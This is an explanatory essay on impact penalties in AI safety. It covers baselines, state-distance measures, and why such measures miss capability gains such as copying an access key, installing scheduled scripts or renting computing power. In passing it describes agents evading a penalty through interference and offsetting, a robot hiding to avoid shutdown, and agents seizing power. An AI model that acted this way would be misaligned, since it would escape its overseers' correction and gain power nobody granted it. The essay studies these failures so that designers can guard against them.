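# Why impact measures based on changes to the world miss gains in an AI agent's abilities

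## Impact penalties and their parts

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has affected something. It is meant to make the agent finish its task without large side effects. The simplest penalties compare the world after the agent has acted with a reference state and penalize the difference. An agent that copies a password or rents computing power may receive almost no penalty, although it can then do far more than before. Several later proposals therefore measure what the agent can do instead of the state of the world.

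### The side-effects problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the direct route is quicker. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. An agent rewarded for only one aspect of its surroundings may cause major disruption to the rest, even for a tiny gain in the task.

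Amodei and colleagues sought a general remedy for side effects for two reasons. Side effects are similar across tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Side effects also tend to be bad, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, and a random disturbance is more likely to spoil that arrangement than to improve it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward into a part for the task and a part for everything else in the environment. Designers can usually write the task part, and a penalty on large changes roughly approximates the rest.

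### States, actions and values

Most work on impact penalties models the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as moving one square. *Transitions* give the probability of each next state after the agent acts. In an example from MIT's *Markov Decision Processes*, pressing a machine's wash button leaves an object clean nine times in ten and dirty the rest of the time. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each action. The *discount factor*, γ, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later. One can also read γ = 0.9 as a one-in-ten chance that the process stops at each step.

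A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state, such as "go round the vase whenever it is in the way". The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing for one step. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) assume that the no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

The *optimal value* V of a state is the discounted reward that an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. The *action value* Q of an action is the discounted reward it can expect if it takes that action first and acts as well as possible from then on. Both describe what the agent *could* obtain, whatever it goes on to do. Suppose the robot is three moves from the far side of the room, with the vase on the second square, and earns 10 on arrival. On the straight route, the reward comes with the third move and γ applies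 twice, so V = 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The route around the vase takes five moves, so the Q of stepping aside is 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. The Q of the no-op is 0.9 × 8.1, or about 7.3, because the robot loses one step.

The vase does not affect any of these numbers. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to specify in the reward what they want done, but not how. For example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because if it is also rewarded for taking pieces, it may find a way to take them and still lose. This is good advice for chess, where there is nothing outside the game to break. An impact penalty puts some of the "how" back into the reward, in a form general enough to use for many tasks.

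### The penalty and its weight

In the formulation of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives at every step

reward − β · d(actual state; baseline state)

The *baseline* is the state that the penalty compares with the actual state. The *deviation measure* d turns the difference between the two into a number. The weight β sets how much is subtracted from the task reward for each unit of deviation.

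Much of the earlier safety work instead used hard constraints, such as requiring that the agent always be able to return to its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues object that such a constraint would forbid a robot to make an omelette, however high the reward, because nobody can unbreak an egg. A penalty lets the agent make irreversible changes when the reward is high enough.

The robot example shows how β does this. The value of d is 1 at the move that breaks the vase and 0 otherwise. The straight route is now worth 8.1 − 0.9β, while the way round is still worth about 6.6, so the robot goes round once β exceeds about 1.7. Suppose the robot also has a cooking task with the same timing: it takes three moves, the finished omelette is worth 10, and the second move breaks eggs, which again gives d = 1. The robot can't make the omelette without breaking eggs, so its only alternative is to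 stand still, which is worth nothing. Cooking is worth 8.1 − 0.9β, so the robot cooks as long as β is below 9. Any β between about 1.7 and 9 therefore saves the vase and still yields an omelette.

Outside such examples, the designer does not know where that range lies. Lindner and colleagues point out that β must also convert units, since d may be measured in broken objects or lost options and the reward in something else. The useful range can be so narrow that a designer who starts with a high β and lowers it in fixed steps may go directly from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, interpret the weight as how strongly the designer believes the reward is wrong, which explains its role but does not give it a value. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the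 weight automatically, raising it after an observed loss and lowering it after safe actions.

### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues' main contribution to penalty design was to treat the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices, each with its own failures. The deviation measure is at fault when the penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, and the baseline is at fault when an agent interferes with events that have nothing to do with it or undoes its own work.

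Krakovna and colleagues tested the choices in gridworlds, which are small grids where an agent moves from square to square. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had given each environment a performance function that reflects what the designer really wants and that the agent never observes. Krakovna and colleagues rescaled this function so that 1 stands for the desired behavior and 0 for the unsafe one. They also used it to pick the best of eight values of the weight β for each penalty, from 0.1 to 300. Designers of real-world systems have no such score to use for tuning, so the results show how well each penalty can work when its weight is well chosen.

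The **starting-state baseline** compares the present state with the one in which the agent began. This works while the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause, even the movement of a clock's hands, and can reduce the penalty by preventing them. In the sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it mostly left the dish alone. Under the starting-state baseline, agents with either of the two more refined deviation measures in the test (relative reachability and attainable utility) removed the sushi and scored 0. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *interference*.

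The **inaction baseline** is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen and has no reason to interfere. However, this baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes what it was rewarded for in order to avoid further penalties. In another environment, a belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so every step on which it stays whole deviates from the baseline and is penalized. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward, it keeps the reward and the penalties stop. Several of the penalties produced this behavior and scored 0. The exceptions were mainly penalties that apply only to irreversible losses. Lifting a vase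 off a belt is reversible, so they gave the agent nothing to offset.

To remove that incentive, Turner and colleagues introduced the **stepwise inaction baseline**, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its *last* action. The agent is penalized for lifting the vase only once, when it lifts it. On the next step the rescued vase is already part of the baseline, so putting it back would bring a new penalty. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, every penalty with this baseline passed both the sushi and the vase environments. For software agents, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also uses a comparison with the no-op to decide which actions have side effects on ledgers, databases, security permissions and production systems.

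Each baseline rests on an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. As Turner and colleagues explain, the starting-state baseline assumes that the initial arrangement is the good one. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way when the agent arrived are what make the world good. The stepwise baseline assumes that those processes, which include people, keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does.

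### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline goes back only one action, but many actions cause damage later. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the drop, the vase is in the air and intact. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent receives no penalty for it.

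*Inaction rollouts* are meant to fix this. After each action, a model of the environment simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing, one starting from the actual state and the other from the baseline state. The vase shatters in the first future but stays on its ledge in the second, so the agent is penalized as soon as it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give the step k moves ahead the weight (1 − γ)γᵏ. If the vase lands three steps after the drop, the weights from that step onward add up to γ³, so with γ = 0.9 the penalty is about 73 percent of the penalty for smashing the vase immediately.

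Even with rollouts, an impact penalty can leave the agent with no reason to prevent some delayed effects. Vika describes a car that must accelerate towards its destination, with a red light and a pedestrian on the road ahead. The rollout from the moment of acceleration predicts the collision, so the agent is penalised then, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, a no-op leads to hitting the pedestrian, so the agent gets no further penalty for driving on and would probably be penalised for stopping. Similarly, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping has no reason to close it behind itself. Braking and closing the door are both desirable forms of offsetting.

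Vika proposes going back to the inaction baseline, allowing all offsetting, and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done. An agent that put the rescued vase back on the belt would then lose reward. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent undesirable offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh bad side effects that come after the task. They add that many tasks have no point at which they are complete, and that an agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

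The no-op itself can be a poor standard of harmlessness. Amodei and colleagues noted that stopping suddenly is not passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes within seconds. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent driving there would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline spills it anyway. A policy such as "follow the road" would be a better baseline there, but someone has to write it for each task.

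### Option sets and capability gains

The harms described so far are changes to the world, such as a removed dish or a broken vase. A designer may also care about what an agent has made itself able to do. An agent's *option set* is the set of outcomes it could bring about from its current state, and a *capability gain* is an enlargement of that set, whether or not the agent uses it. For example, a robot locked in an office gains capability when it gets the key, even if it never leaves, because it could now affect the whole building rather than just the office.

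Amodei and colleagues gave an everyday reason to penalize gains in an agent's abilities. One might prefer that a cleaning robot not bring its bucket of water into a room with delicate electronics, even if it doesn't plan to pour any out, because an accident or a later mistake could damage the equipment.

Turner and colleagues were concerned that an agent might avoid correction. Suppose a factory robot's model predicts that doing nothing will lead to shutdown, and that the robot can earn no reward once it is off. If the robot hides in the factory, it can still do many things that it could not do when switched off. This is a gain compared with doing nothing, so a penalty that counts only losses does not apply, even though the designers can no longer fix a faulty reward. On a larger scale, the introduction to the podcast AXRP's 2021 interview with Krakovna gives seizing the power supply or the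 world's computers as examples of the drastic actions that limits on impact might prevent.

In a comment under Vika's post, Alex Turner distinguished two purposes of impact measures. One is to prevent undesirable side effects, such as broken vases, and the other is to stop very capable agents from seeking power on a catastrophic scale. Turner gave priority to the second, arguing that controlling a superhuman agent's side effects is hopeless without it. A penalty designed to prevent side effects can serve this second purpose only if its deviation measure increases when the agent's option set grows.

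## Distance between world states

The simplest deviation measure compares descriptions of the two states directly. To compute a *state distance*, the designer picks a list of features, such as whether the vase is whole and where each chair stands, and adds up how far each one differs between the actual state and the baseline:

d(s; b) = w₁·|φ₁(s) − φ₁(b)| + … + wₙ·|φₙ(s) − φₙ(b)|

Here s is the actual state, b is the baseline, φᵢ is the value of feature i, and wᵢ is its weight. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives a more general form in which another rule, such as taking the largest single difference, can replace the sum. Neither form includes what the agent could do next, so a capability gain adds to the penalty only if it happens to change a listed feature.

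### Choosing features and weights

Suppose the robot with the box can take two routes. On the straight route it breaks the vase, and on the other it pushes three chairs aside and leaves them there. The box ends up across the room either way, which adds 1 to both distances.

| Description of the room | Straight route | Other route |
|---|---|---|
| One feature per object, all weights 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
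| The same features, but the vase has weight 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| One feature each for the box, the vase and the furniture as a whole, all weights 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The distance measure ranks the same two outcomes in opposite orders, or as tied, depending on how the world state is described. Under the first description, the robot has a reason to break the vase.

Amodei and colleagues illustrate this with a spinning fan, which is either constant or always changing, depending on how it is described. If the only feature is whether the fan is on, a running fan never changes. If the feature is the angle of the blades, the fan changes at every moment. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot then receives a penalty almost all the time and can avoid it by stopping the blades at their original angle. Under the on/off description, the robot would be penalized for stopping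 the fan.

Describing the world in more detail does not solve the problem. In *Worrying about the Vase*, TurnTrout considers the extreme case of measuring the total displacement of all particles, and objects that random events across the universe would dominate the measure. Tracking large objects is no safer. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that someone has to specify which features matter to people. This removes part of the appeal of impact penalties, which designers wanted so that they could avoid listing everything of value.

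The right weights also depend on what the penalty is for. The blog post *low impact versus low side effects* uses the surface temperature of Venus as an example. If an AI cures cancer and Venus warms by one degree, most people would accept the trade, so a penalty against harmful side effects should give that temperature a low weight. A penalty meant to contain a powerful AI should give the temperature a very high weight, because only an immensely powerful AI could change it.

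### Distance from the starting state

Amodei and colleagues call it "very naive" to penalize an agent for distance from the initial state, because the agent would interfere with natural processes and with other agents.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tested such a penalty in a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbors are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns on marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its score and represent the surroundings it should leave alone. The penalty subtracts λ whenever a cell departs from its starting value and gives λ back if the agent resets the cell.

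In levels where nothing moved by itself, the penalty reduced damage, but the agent also completed less of the task. On the removal task, the agent without a penalty completed 0.76 of the task and did 0.27 of the possible damage to green patterns. With λ = 1 the figures were 0.70 and 0.19, and with λ = 2 they were 0.53 and 0.10.

Other levels contained "spawners", which create yellow cells at random. A penalty of only λ = 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 0.09, about what chance produces, to 0.91. The agent was destroying new cells to return the grid to its starting state, as Amodei and colleagues had predicted. In another task, the agent only had to reach an exit through moving patterns. A penalty of λ = 0.1 reduced its success rate from 64 percent to 6.7 percent without reducing the damage.

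### Distance from a passive future

Amodei and colleagues next suggest comparing the agent's future with one in which it stays passive, much like the inaction baseline. An undisturbed fan now adds nothing to the distance, even if the feature is the angle of its blades, because the blades turn the same way in both futures. But if the robot bumps the fan and slows it for a moment, the angles may differ from then on.

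Many real environments amplify small disturbances. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a state very different from the one that follows a no-op. With a high penalty weight, the agent therefore does nothing. A low weight lets it act, but the penalty then fails to distinguish serious damage from harmless chaotic change. Coarser features help only partly, because a change in the weather alters them too. An advanced system may also need to revise its features to predict well, in which case the designer loses control over how coarse they are.

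To score their agents, Wainwright and Eckersley compared distributions of states instead of single states. After each episode, they ran the level for another 1,000 steps and recorded how often each type of cell occupied each square. They did the same for a copy of the level in which the agent had never acted. They then computed the *earth-mover distance*, the smallest total change needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a cell k squares adds tanh(k/5) to the total, which is 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, while adding or removing a cell adds 1. A count of changed squares would instead rank moving a cell as the larger change, because moving it changes two squares and removing it changes one.

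Wainwright and Eckersley used this measure only for testing. It requires a full simulation of the level, and an agent trained on it might learn to score well without learning to avoid side effects in general.

### The world with and without the AI

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) wanted a penalty that would still work for an AI much more capable than people. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never starts. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI maximizes u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R is the impact and μ is the penalty weight. They bound u so that a huge gain in the task cannot justify a huge impact.

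At the level of atoms, the worlds with and without the AI always differ. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by millions or billions of varied features, an approach they call "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these features have the same values. If V is one combination of values, the impact is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any combination:

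R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the features. But the designer must leave out any feature that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its electricity consumption.

Using probabilities is meant to deal with chaos. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for the candidate who wins. The AI has changed the result, but it could not have predicted this, so its estimate of each candidate's chances is almost the same given X or ¬X.

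Armstrong and Levinstein hope that with enough varied features, an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. They concede that an AI already in control of the world could set the features to any values, so the penalty has to take effect before that. A smaller gain in power, such as copying a password, could leave all the features undisturbed.

R is also less sensitive than this hope requires. If there are 30 independent features, each equally likely to be high or low, then without the AI each of the roughly one billion combinations has a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI takes complete control of one feature, half of the combinations become impossible and the rest become twice as likely, so R is only about one in a billion. Even if the AI controls 20 features, R is only about 0.001. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum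 could also work. For instance, comparing the features one at a time would give 0.5 as soon as the AI controlled one of them.

Such a strict penalty would also rule out most useful work, so Armstrong and Levinstein add exemptions. One compares a world where the machine outputs a message from the AI with a world where it outputs the same message from a random generator. The penalty then covers everything except the content of the message, which could still be dangerous.

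Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's schemes uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each computes one coordinate and cares only about the case in which the other AI is off. The laser would then miss, so each AI expects to have little impact, but together they deflect the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that several low-impact AIs could also combine to have a large impact that nobody intended.

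### Penalizing only the final difference

If the penalty at each step is proportional to the current distance, the robot pays repeatedly for one lasting change and also pays for a chair that it moves aside and later puts back. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, penalize the *change* in distance instead. As Naiff and Goel write it out, the penalty for one step is

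γ · d(next state; next baseline) − d(current state; current baseline)

This is usually positive when the distance grows and always negative when it shrinks, which in effect gives back earlier penalties. Wainwright and Eckersley's rule of returning λ for each reset cell is the same idea without discounting.

Griffin and colleagues proved that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact, because most of the terms cancel. If the distance is zero at the start, d₁ after the first step and d₂ after the second, then the first step contributes γd₁. The second contributes γ(γd₂ − d₁), which cancels γd₁ and leaves γ²d₂. The third step cancels γ²d₂ in the same way, and so on, so the total after T steps is γᵀ times the final distance.

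For example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose the robot moves a chair on its first step and returns it on its third. The distances after the three steps are 1, 1 and 0, so the step penalties are 0.9, −0.1 and −1. After discounting, they add up to 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.81 = 0. If the robot breaks the vase on its first step instead, the distance stays at 1 and the step penalties are 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1. The discounted total is 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.081 = 0.729, which is 0.9³.

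In gridworld tests, Griffin and colleagues found that such penalties prevented side effects while letting the agent complete its task. The penalties also work with model-free algorithms, which learn from experience without a model of how the environment responds. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021) had earlier proposed a related measure of impact and treated the task and the impact as separate objectives.

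The cancellation also weakens the penalty in longer episodes, because the factor γᵀ shrinks. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for the broken vase is about 0.12 after 20 steps. In a task that never ends, the total penalty goes to zero, so the best policy is the same as with no penalty.

The theorem also does not fix the problems caused by a bad baseline. Under the inaction baseline, the agent that rescued the vase from the belt can still recover the penalty by putting the vase back. The stepwise inaction baseline would remove that incentive, but it does not work with this penalty because one step after the robot breaks a vase, the baseline includes the broken vase. The distance then returns to zero, and the robot recovers the whole penalty.

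### Where state distance works well

State distance takes little compute to measure, because the designer only has to compare two descriptions of the world, without estimating what the agent could do. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained SafeLife agents with a penalty on distance from the starting state. Each run took six hours on a graphics processor, the same as with no penalty. Runs with attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in what the agent could achieve, took eight hours.

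The penalty on changed cells also protected the green patterns well. In two of the three tasks without spawners, it prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation, although the agent earned less reward in all three. Turner and colleagues explain that in these static levels, the number of changed cells closely tracks the damage to green patterns. In the task with spawners, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

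State distance is therefore a reasonable choice when little changes on its own and the damage is visible in the listed features. Some tests of software agents make a similar comparison between the final contents of a database and the contents it should have. Naiff and Goel add that a state distance measure gives the same result whether the agent does the damage itself or builds another agent to do it, because it compares only states of the world.

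Even in a static room, though, changes of equal distance can have very different consequences. Turner and colleagues note that a penalty on state change does not distinguish between moving a box and wedging it irreversibly in a corner. The box is out of place in both cases, but the agent can put it back only in the first.

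## Gaining abilities with almost no change to the world

State distance can miss an agent's gains in ability as well as its losses. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A state distance depends only on the descriptions of the two states.
2. What an agent can do next also depends on the transitions out of its state, which determine how the world responds to each action.
3. Two states can have almost the same description and still differ greatly in what can follow from them.

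The distance between the actual state and the baseline can therefore be close to zero even when the agent has far more options than before.

### The access-key example

An agent looks after ten files on a computer. The state records whether each file is in its old or new version and whether the agent has a copy of an access key. These eleven two-valued features give 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible states. At the start, every file is in its old version and the agent has no key. At each step the agent can do nothing, switch one file to its other version, copy the key, or delete its copy. It can switch only file 1 unless it has the key, which lets it switch any of the ten. Nothing changes unless the agent acts.

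In the *closing case*, the agent can copy the key only at the first step, perhaps because an administrator has left it on the screen and is about to log out. In the *open case*, the key sits in a shared folder and the agent can copy it at any time.

If the agent does nothing at the first step, the files stay old and the agent has no key, so all three baselines give the same comparison state. The table shows the state distance for each act, with every weight set to 1, and the number of file arrangements the agent can bring about afterwards.

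| First step | Distance, all 11 features | Distance, files only | Arrangements, closing case | Arrangements, open case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Switch file 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Copy the key | 1 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Copying the key changes one feature in eleven, the same as a routine edit of file 1. If the designer describes only the files and leaves out the agent's memory, copying changes nothing. In the closing case, however, copying raises the number of possible file arrangements from 2 to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The agent loses nothing by copying, because it can always delete its copy. The alternative rule that Naiff and Goel describe, which takes the largest single difference, is no better, because it gives the same distance of 1 for copying the key, editing file 1 and rewriting all ten files.

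In the open case, the agent can bring about all 1,024 arrangements even without the key, because it can fetch the key first. Copying it now only saves a step later. With the key, the agent can produce 11 arrangements within one further step and 56 within two, compared with 2 and 11 without it. If there is no time limit, copying the key does not enlarge the option set, so it is not a capability gain. It becomes one if the agent has a deadline or if somebody might remove the key. For example, if there is a one-in-ten chance that the administrator clears the folder before the next step, an agent that waits has the same chance of being left with only two arrangements.

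A designer might hope to prevent the copying by raising the penalty weight β. Suppose the designer wants only file 1 updated, but has carelessly set a reward of 3 for each file that the agent updates. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, each change costs β once. Ignoring discounting, updating file 1 is worth 3 − β, so the agent does it if β is below 3. In the closing case, copying the key and then updating the other nine files is worth

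9 × (3 − β) − β = 27 − 10β

which is positive if β is below 2.7. Only a β between 2.7 and 3 makes the agent update file 1 and leave the key alone. If the key opened 99 other files instead of nine, the range would shrink to between 2.97 and 3, because the penalty for copying stays the same while the benefit grows. If the description leaves out the agent's memory, no value of β works.

### Testing the premises

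The first premise follows from the definition of a state distance, whose formula contains feature values and weights but no transition probabilities. If somebody changes the lock so that the key opens nothing, the distance between having the key and not having it is still 1. Inaction rollouts include some transitions, but only those that occur when the agent does nothing. In the access-key example, the agent never uses the key in these rollouts, so the two simulated futures differ by the same single feature at every step.

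Other kinds of distance between states do take the agent's actions into account. *MICo* (2021), a paper on how learning systems can represent states, describes one called the *bisimulation metric*. Two states are close under this metric if they give similar immediate rewards and lead to states that are also close. The distance between two states limits how far their optimal values can differ, so states with very different optimal values cannot be close.

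The first premise therefore does not cover every possible distance between states. But the bisimulation metric depends on a particular reward. If the agent earns reward only for the version of file 1, the key never changes its reward, so the distance between having the key and not having it is 0. If the reward counts all ten files, the distance is large. A designer who wants the metric to reflect the key has to choose a reward for which the key is useful. The metric then measures what the agent could obtain rather than just how the world looks.

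Changing the lock also supports the second premise. The description of the agent's state stays the same, but the agent can no longer switch files 2 to 10. Krakovna and colleagues define how reachable one state is from another using the best available action, the probability of each next state, and the reachability of the target from there. A new lock changes those probabilities, so it can change reachability.

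In a Markov decision process, the state is supposed to include everything that matters for what happens next. If the rules of the environment are fixed, two states with the same complete description must have the same option set, so every capability gain changes at least one feature. This limits the conclusion, because the distance can be exactly zero only if the designer has left something out of the description, such as the agent's memory, or given it no weight. But even a complete description includes only the fact that the agent has the key, and how many files the key opens depends on the transitions.

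The third premise is only that such pairs of states can exist, and the closing case is one example. *The Laplacian in RL* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2018) discusses a similar problem in a grid with two rooms, where an agent has to reach a goal square. Rewarding the agent for having coordinates close to the goal's ignores the walls, so the agent is likely to get stuck with a poor policy. For example, two squares directly across the wall from each other are 1 apart in coordinates, but if the only gap in the wall is ten rows away, they are 21 moves apart. If the wall had no gap, an agent on either square could reach only the squares in its own room.

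Wu and colleagues instead computed distances from how an agent moves between states when it acts at random. Agents that learned from these distances did better in mazes than agents rewarded for closeness in coordinates. But these distances are the same in both directions, so even a distance that reflects the layout of the walls can fail to distinguish gaining a key from losing one.

### Credentials, code and computing power

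People deliberately create pairs of states like these in computer systems, so designers perhaps can't ignore them. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a standard for access to web services, describes "bearer tokens", which give access to anyone who possesses them. Physically, an agent that copies a token only stores a short string of characters. The original stays where it was, and nobody else loses access. But the agent can now do whatever the token permits, which might be reading one calendar or deleting a company's records. A copy with one wrong character would take up the same amount of memory but give no access.

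In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured what happens when an agent logs in to a simulated shop's administration site. They altered the site so that the agent first had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. Logging in earned no reward of its own. The language model GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. It failed without that memory, as did the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

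Song and colleagues then estimated how much information the agent's typing carried about the pages it would see later. The average was 0.268 bits for valid entries and −0.094 bits for invalid ones. They attribute the negative figure to their approximation method. For passwords alone, the averages were 0.154 and −0.112 bits. For usernames, the difference between valid and invalid entries was not statistically significant, possibly because a correct username doesn't give access without the password.

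Typing a valid password changes the page in much the same way as typing an invalid one, since each is a short string in the same box. The site responds differently to them, as the third premise requires. The estimate depends on what the agent went on to do, so it is only indirect evidence of the size of the agent's option set. Song and colleagues also caution that more options do not always mean more capability. In a salary negotiation, for example, one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

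Writing code can also give an agent new abilities with little physical change. A script of a few dozen lines changes only a few kilobytes on a disk, but it lets the agent rename ten thousand files with one command instead of ten thousand actions. If the script runs on a schedule, it can keep working after someone switches the agent off. A state distance that counts changed bytes gives similar values for the script and a shopping list of the same length, and a much larger value for a long, harmless log file.

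Most code resembles the open case. An agent that can write a script today can usually write it tomorrow, so it mainly gains speed by writing the script now. It gains more if it might lose the chance later, for instance if it can install a scheduled script now but may lose permission to do so. Credentials can belong to either case. The agent can read a password on a permanent notice board at any time, but it may have only one chance to read a password that appears briefly on somebody's screen.

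Renting computing power leaves more evidence. The provider's records change, money leaves an account, and processors in a data center run the agent's programs. With a thousand rented machines, the agent can finish in an hour a search that would take one machine about six weeks, if the work can be divided. It could also run many copies of itself. Renting more machines costs more, so a state distance that includes spending would at least be larger for a thousand machines than for one.

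Spending is still a poor measure of what the agent gains. The bill can be the same whether the machines render a film or run copies of the agent, and free credits or a stolen account can keep the agent's own spending at zero. Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme has to leave out electricity use, which would be another obvious feature to include.

These gains matter for a penalty only if the agent has a reason to seek them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more resources or greater freedom of action can help a system pursue another objective, even if the system does not value them for themselves. They add that whether this happens depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power.

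In the access-key example, an agent that earns reward only for file 1 has no use for the key, so even a tiny penalty stops it from copying the key. An agent that earns reward for every file has a strong reason to copy it. In general, an agent can ignore options it does not need, so having more options never lowers the best result it could obtain, apart from what it loses by acquiring them. A penalty based on state distance often adds very little to that loss.

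### Turner's case against world states

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Alex Turner (posting as TurnTrout, 2019) makes the broader claim that impact is not mainly a matter of how much the state of the world changes. The essay is about what people mean when they call an event a big deal.

TurnTrout had once proposed that impact is closely related to change in the identities of objects. The essay includes an exercise in which readers look for cases where this rule disagrees with their intuitions. TurnTrout's own list includes losing your keys, being locked in a room, failing a critical test and losing your sight. Lost keys may have moved only a few meters from their owner's pocket, but the owner can't get into the house. Locking somebody in a room only requires moving a bolt a few centimeters.

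Large changes can also matter very little. If something rearranged stars that nobody could ever reach, the state of the universe would change enormously, but people would be no worse off. In a comment under the essay, Kaj Sotala gives a similar example with a pile of money. Its owner can easily spend it if it is fifty steps away in any direction. Moving it from the Moon to Alpha Centauri makes no practical difference, because the owner can't reach it in either place.

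TurnTrout also asks readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus while having no idea what anything is made of. The bonus would presumably feel just as important as it does to someone who knows about atoms. TurnTrout concludes from such cases that impact happens to agents, through changes in their ability to get what they want. The same event can therefore have a large impact on one person and none on another. *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019), an earlier post in the same series, gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a lot to late commuters and hardly at all to anyone else.

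TurnTrout concedes that a physical difference is "necessary, but not sufficient" for an event to feel impactful. The same qualification applies to the second premise, since a capability gain always changes something in a complete description of the world.

Some commenters disagreed with the essay, including Ricardo Meneghin, who questioned whether jumbling the stars is a huge change. He argued that only an infinitely powerful computer could compare complete descriptions of the universe, and that a useful agent has a simpler internal picture that gives weight to what matters. He thought a distance within that picture would give designers a good impact measure without extra work.

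This is a reasonable answer to the example of the stars, which a useful agent might not represent at all, but it is less convincing for the access key. An agent's representation of the world reflects what is useful for its own task, which may not be what people care about. Even if the representation includes the key, the distance between having the key and not having it need not increase with the number of files the key opens.

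Daniel Filan objected to the method of analyzing the English word "impact". Filan would rather start from situations where an AI system might have an undesirably high impact and look for what they have in common. TurnTrout replied that this was mostly a choice about presentation, and that people's intuitions about impact happen to be clear and to lead to the behavior designers want. In another reply, TurnTrout said the theory explained why people find things impactful but did not yet specify what designers should implement.

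Filan's objection is a strong one, because a penalty does not have to match people's sense of impact to be useful. Counting changed cells protected the green patterns in SafeLife's static levels, even though it is not a theory of impact. A mismatch is dangerous when it lets the agent do harm with little penalty. The mismatch over the stars is harmless because no agent can reach them, but an agent may have both the opportunity and a reason to copy a key.

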